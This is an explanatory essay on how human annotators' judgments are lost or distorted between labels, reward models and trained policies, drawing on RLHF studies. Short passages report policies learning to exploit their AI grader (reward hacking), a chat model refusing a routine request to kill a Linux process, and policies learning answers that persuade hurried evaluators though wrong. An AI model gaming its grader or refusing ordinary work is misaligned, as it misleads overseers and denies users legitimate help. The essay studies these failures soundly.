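Human disagreement is the hardest thing for an AI judge to replace. A developer can record a judge's 70% confidence in the brief headache answer, but that number measures the model's uncertainty and needn't match the share of people who would choose that answer. Ten different AI models would disagree somewhat, but their disagreement would reflect how companies built them, including the values each model picked up from its pretraining text. In Coyne's terms, an AI judge can extend its designers' judgment and supply evidence about facts. It has no authority of its own, and its choices are evidence of a community's views only if somebody has checked them against that community. Even then, Ghafouri and colleagues warn that their doubts about human judgments also apply to constitutional AI wherever it treats those judgments as the correct answer.

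The judge and the trained model may also make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong about 5% of medical facts. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same fact 0.25% of the time. If both come from the same base model and their errors coincide, the figure is 5%. When they share a mistake, the judge rewards it every time, so collecting more of its labels doesn't help.

Even if the policy and the judge make different errors at first, training can teach the policy to exploit the judge's errors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement. But we would expect the same behaviour from a policy that had learned to follow its grader, as o3's later checkpoints did in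 tests by Højmark and colleagues.

People can look for shared errors by rechecking a random sample of the AI judge's choices, preferably on answers from the current policy. About 400 comparisons are enough to estimate the rate of agreement to within five percentage points. Finding the pairs where people disagree but the judge gives a single verdict requires several annotators per pair, which brings back some of the expense the judge was supposed to save.

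## Can the loss be measured from one end to the other?

Several of the steps between annotators and the trained model come with a percentage, and it is tempting to multiply them. Two InstructGPT annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Suppose both were trying to report the same underlying judgment and made mistakes independently. If each is right with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

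p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

This gives p ≈ 0.84. The reward model that Revel and colleagues studied ranked 74% of pairs the way the annotator had. If it copies labels and makes its own mistakes in copying, it matches the underlying judgment when it copies a correct label or miscopies a wrong one:

0.84 × 0.74 + 0.16 × 0.26 ≈ 0.66

On this reckoning, 84% of the labels and 66% of the reward model's verdicts match what annotators really thought, where guessing would give 50%.

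But the same two percentages could mean that the reward model is slightly better than the annotators. Suppose it doesn't copy labels, and instead makes mistakes about the underlying judgment that are unrelated to the annotator's. If it is right with probability q, then

0.84q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.74

and q ≈ 0.85. Many of the mismatches are then the annotator's mistakes, and even a perfect reward model would match only 84% of the labels.

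A real reward model is probably somewhere in between. It learns from thousands of labels about similar comparisons, so random mistakes mostly cancel out, but it also learns any mistakes that annotators share.

The two percentages also come from different projects. The 74% is for HH-RLHF pairs that the reward model was trained on, and on HH-RLHF the researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. If we put 63% into the same equations, annotators would be right 75% of the time and the reward model 97%, which is hard to believe of such a small model.

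There may also be no underlying judgment to match, since if annotators always split 84 to 16 purely on taste, any two would also agree 73% of the time.

### What later steps can't recover

Information theory offers a firmer result, the data-processing inequality. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the annotators' judgments affect the policy only through the labels, then

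information about the judgments in the policy ≤ information about the judgments in the labels

When a judgment is equally likely to go either way, a label that is right 84% of the time provides 0.37 bits of information, and a verdict that is right 66% of the time provides 0.08. If a developer replaces a seven-to-three vote with one label for the brief headache answer, no reward model or training method can recover the three dissenting votes from that label.

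The inequality applies to the dataset as a whole, so a reward model can be more accurate than any single label. It also sets only an upper limit on how much information about annotators' preferences survives, and a model can retain that information without acting in line with it. The flipped sign in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment destroyed no information about what annotators liked, but it trained the policy to produce the opposite.

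The condition about labels fails for language models because human judgment also reaches the policy through the pretraining text. The policy can therefore reflect at most the human judgment contained in the labels and that text together. For example, it can give the correct dose of a painkiller from the pretraining text even if most annotators chose the wrong one.

This makes the labels' contribution hard to measure. If annotators approve of 80% of a trained model's answers, they might have approved of most of them even if the model had never been trained on the labels. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in mathematics. Reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged maths answers better than those built on Llama models ten times the size, and the choice of preference data made no clear difference. Skill at maths isn't a value judgment,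 but the result shows how much of a reward model's performance can come from the model it was built on.

### Reversing labels on purpose

A more direct approach is to damage one step by a known amount and observe the result. Wu reversed a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF, trained two reward models (86 million and 2 billion parameters) on the altered data, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. The table gives the smaller model's loss of accuracy, the loss we would expect if the model copied the labels along with their mistakes, and the best-fitting gap between the two headache answers after the same damage.

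| Labels reversed | Drop in accuracy | Expected drop from copying | Gap between the headache answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 3.5 points | 0.66 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 7.0 | 0.49 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 10.4 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 17.4 | 0 |

Up to 30%, the actual drop is less than half the expected drop. This is good evidence that reward models average out random mistakes and good reason to distrust the 66% figure.

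The reward margin, which is how far the chosen answer's score exceeds the rejected one's on average, was more sensitive to reversed labels. It halved when Wu had reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Wu concludes that ordinary accuracy tests can miss serious damage. The headache column suggests a less alarming explanation, since reversing 20% of the labels at random turns a 70–30 vote into 62–38, which narrows the gap but leaves the brief answer ahead.

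Whether a narrower gap matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. Best-of-n uses only their order. Under the penalised objective, the policy depends on the gap divided by β, so halving every gap has the same effect as doubling the KL coefficient. The labels still favour the better response, but the reference model has more influence over the result.

Wu also tested best-of-n directly. A small Google model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, the damaged reward models selected the answers they scored highest, and the undamaged reward model scored the selections. With clean labels, selection raised the score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the damage increased and practically disappeared once half the labels were reversed. It had to disappear at that point, because labels reversed at random half the time contain no information about the annotators' choices.

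Developers could learn nothing about this from the damaged reward models' own scores. The scores rose with every increase in n, even for the model trained on random labels, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two. Training on random labels also hadn't made that model neutral, since its ranking of answers had a correlation of 0.39 with their length.

The judge was a reward model rather than a person, and Wu didn't run full reinforcement learning. Real mistakes also aren't spread evenly. When Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the margin nearly vanished, while reversing those on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Annotators probably waver most on close pairs, but an annotator who wavers picks the other answer about half the time, and Wu reversed all of these labels.

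### Changing a step and testing the policy

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) varied several steps in the process and tested the trained models. The researchers had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Many of the answers were offensive because they came from a model without the usual safety training. The researchers then trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, mainly with DPO, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' new answers from 0 to 1.

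The largest differences came from how they merged ratings. There were 1,761 answers with about three raters each.

| What went into training | Approximate number of toxicity ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| The average, rounded to a point on the scale | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 260 | −0.039 |

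Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement reduces toxicity 53% more than majority voting does. But they didn't equalise the amount of training data in this comparison, although they did when comparing groups of annotators and training methods. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, so the models trained only on answers with full consensus had roughly a twentieth as many ratings to learn from as the models trained on every rating. That difference alone might explain most of the full-consensus models' poor result.

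The rounded average reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating did, even though averaging hides disagreement. One "strongly agree" and one "strongly disagree" become "neutral", just as two neutral ratings do. So the benefit may come from using everyone's rating to place an answer on the scale, rather than from showing the model that people disagree. Majority voting starts with as many ratings as the rounded average but was little better than using one person's rating. With three raters and five options there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random.

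The other steps also had measurable effects. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, and training on the same ratings converted to two points reduced it by 0.198, although the conversion dropped neutral ratings and so again left less data. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and high emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. In GRPO, the policy writes new answers during training that no participant had rated, so this gap may depend on how those answers were rewarded.

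A model can become less toxic without following the annotators' judgments more closely. A model that refused every request would have very low toxicity, however the annotators had rated its training data. Models trained only on ratings of emotional awareness became less toxic by about 0.146, nearly as much as the models trained on majority votes about toxicity.

The comparison between men and women shows how the two measures can conflict. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, and models trained on men's ratings wrote answers that scored 0.035 higher for toxicity than those from models trained on women's ratings. The models trained on women's ratings were better by GPT-4o-mini's standard, but both sets may have been equally faithful to the ratings they were trained on, since a model that follows men's judgments should presumably allow some things that women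 would call toxic. Two experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time on 50 answers, which supports using the scores to measure toxicity but can't show whether the men would have preferred the models trained on their ratings.

### Why an accurate reward model can train a poor policy

Most developers test the reward model instead of the policy as a shortcut. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls the weakness in this approach objective mismatch. Developers train the reward model to predict choices, train the policy to raise the reward, and then evaluate the policy some other way, so success at one step may not carry over to the next. One of the paper's examples is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program.

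Accuracy counts how often the reward model puts two answers in the right order. It ignores how far apart it scores them, and the distance affects how fast the policy learns. If the policy gives the brief headache answer with probability p and otherwise the cautious one, a training step pushes it towards the higher-scoring answer in proportion to

p × (1 − p) × (difference between the scores)

A reward model that scores the answers 0.01 apart is as accurate as one that scores them 0.85 apart, but its training signal is 85 times weaker. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this using reward variance, which measures how widely the scores of the policy's own answers are spread. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times lower,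 this minimum is ten times longer.

Putting all scores on a common scale, as developers usually do, doesn't solve the problem. A reward model can score sensible answers far above nonsense and still give nearly equal scores to the sensible answers a policy writes. For the same reason, a reward model may suit one policy and not another. Razin and colleagues tested this using ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and a 2.8-billion-parameter model as the policy.

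| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| The true reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| The true reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

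The perfectly accurate reward with compressed gaps improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one learned reward model did better than the true reward. Across six reward models (five learned ones and the true reward with compressed gaps), improvement after one pass correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

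The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. The researchers built one of the six reward models to be accurate and slow, and they note that the sign can change with the choice of models. With longer training, the learned reward models stopped helping sooner and could make the policy worse. For best-of-n, where only the order of the responses matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

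The theory also implies that training changes the policy less on questions that divide people. A 95–5 vote produces a gap of 2.94, about three and a half times the gap from a 70–30 vote. After a short training run, the policy may have learned what nearly all annotators want while still answering contested questions much as the reference model did.

### Benchmarks and finished policies

Later comparisons found the same difference between best-of-n and full training. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers, and the results correlated at 0.87 with scores on their benchmark. They also trained policies with 17 reward models using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF method. In that test, the benchmark could identify poor reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies.

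Some of the highest-scoring reward models trained much worse policies because they were built on a different starting model from the policy's. So a developer can't safely pick the top reward model from a public ranking. Malik and colleagues recommend applying its training recipe to a suitable starting model instead. They judged the policies mainly on tasks such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, so even their strong best-of-n result provides little evidence about fidelity to annotators.

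Individual preferences seem harder still to predict from a benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how benchmarks ranked reward models with how well those models worked in use. Its own rankings correlated at 0.26 with the best-of-n results and 0.37 with the PPO results, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two alternatives. These correlations seem to be based on only six reward models, in which case even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

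In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason why two nearly equally accurate AI judges can have very different effects. They trained the same policy twice, with a different judge supplying the reward each time. The judges' accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

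The judge behind the collapse chose the right answer for a poor reason more often than the other judge did. On HelpSteer3, 59% of its correct choices came with reasoning that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for the other judge. In one of the paper's examples, someone says a presentation went terribly, and a judge picks the comforting reply because it has bullet points. A policy trained on these verdicts can earn the same reward by adding bullet points to a cold reply. But two judges are too few to establish what caused the collapse, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote most of the reference explanations and checked the judges' reasoning against them.

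### A study that could measure the loss

Existing experiments already include most of what a better measurement needs. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators judge the finished InstructGPT policy, including annotators who had supplied none of its training labels. Ali and colleagues varied the steps between the labels and the finished policy. A study that combined the two would have the same people supply the labels and later judge the finished policies, without knowing which policy produced which answer.

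The experiment would need several annotators for each comparison and a record of what each one chose. The researchers could then check whether the three people who wanted warnings about headache pills are less satisfied with a policy trained on majority votes than with one trained on every label. Both policies should learn from the same number of labels. Annotators should also judge responses to new prompts, because a policy could do well on the original ones by memorising them.

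The researchers would have to repeat some comparisons to find out how much agreement is possible. If people repeat only 68% of their choices, as in the small test described earlier, even an ideal predictor would be right between 68% and 80% of the time. It would be right 68% of the time if people choose at random on most pairs and always make the same choice on the rest, and 80% if their preferences are equally strong on every pair.

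To separate the effect of the labels from that of pretraining, the study could include a policy trained on the same comparisons with a random half of the labels reversed. This policy would go through every step but receive none of the annotators' judgment from the labels. If annotators approved of 60% of its answers and 75% of those from the policy trained on the real labels, the labels would account for 15 percentage points. Comparing both policies with the untrained reference model would show what the training process changes by itself, such as the length of answers.

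Approval alone wouldn't show whether a policy preserves disagreement. To test that, the researchers could have each policy answer the headache question 100 times and compare the share of cautious answers with the share of annotators who wanted a cautious answer. A policy that always gave the brief answer might win more approval but represent the vote less accurately, so the study should report both results.

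Detecting a 55–45 preference between two policies takes about 800 independent comparisons, which is affordable. Training the policies would cost more, because the effect of one step can depend on another, so the steps have to be tested in combination. In the headache example with an even reference model and β at 1, keeping every label produces the brief answer 70% of the time. If majority voting widens the reward gap between the answers to 5, the share rises to 99%. At β = 0.1, both methods produce the brief answer more than 99.9% of the time, so an experiment at that setting alone would wrongly suggest that majority voting makes no difference. Testing every combination of two settings for each of five steps would require 32 policies, and more if the researchers repeated training runs to measure chance variation.

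The annotators' final verdicts could still be wrong, since the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment approved many wrong answers that were persuasive. The researchers could give a random half of the annotators more time and access to reliable sources. If those annotators rejected answers that the others accepted, the policy would have learned to give answers that people accept on a quick impression but would reject after checking.
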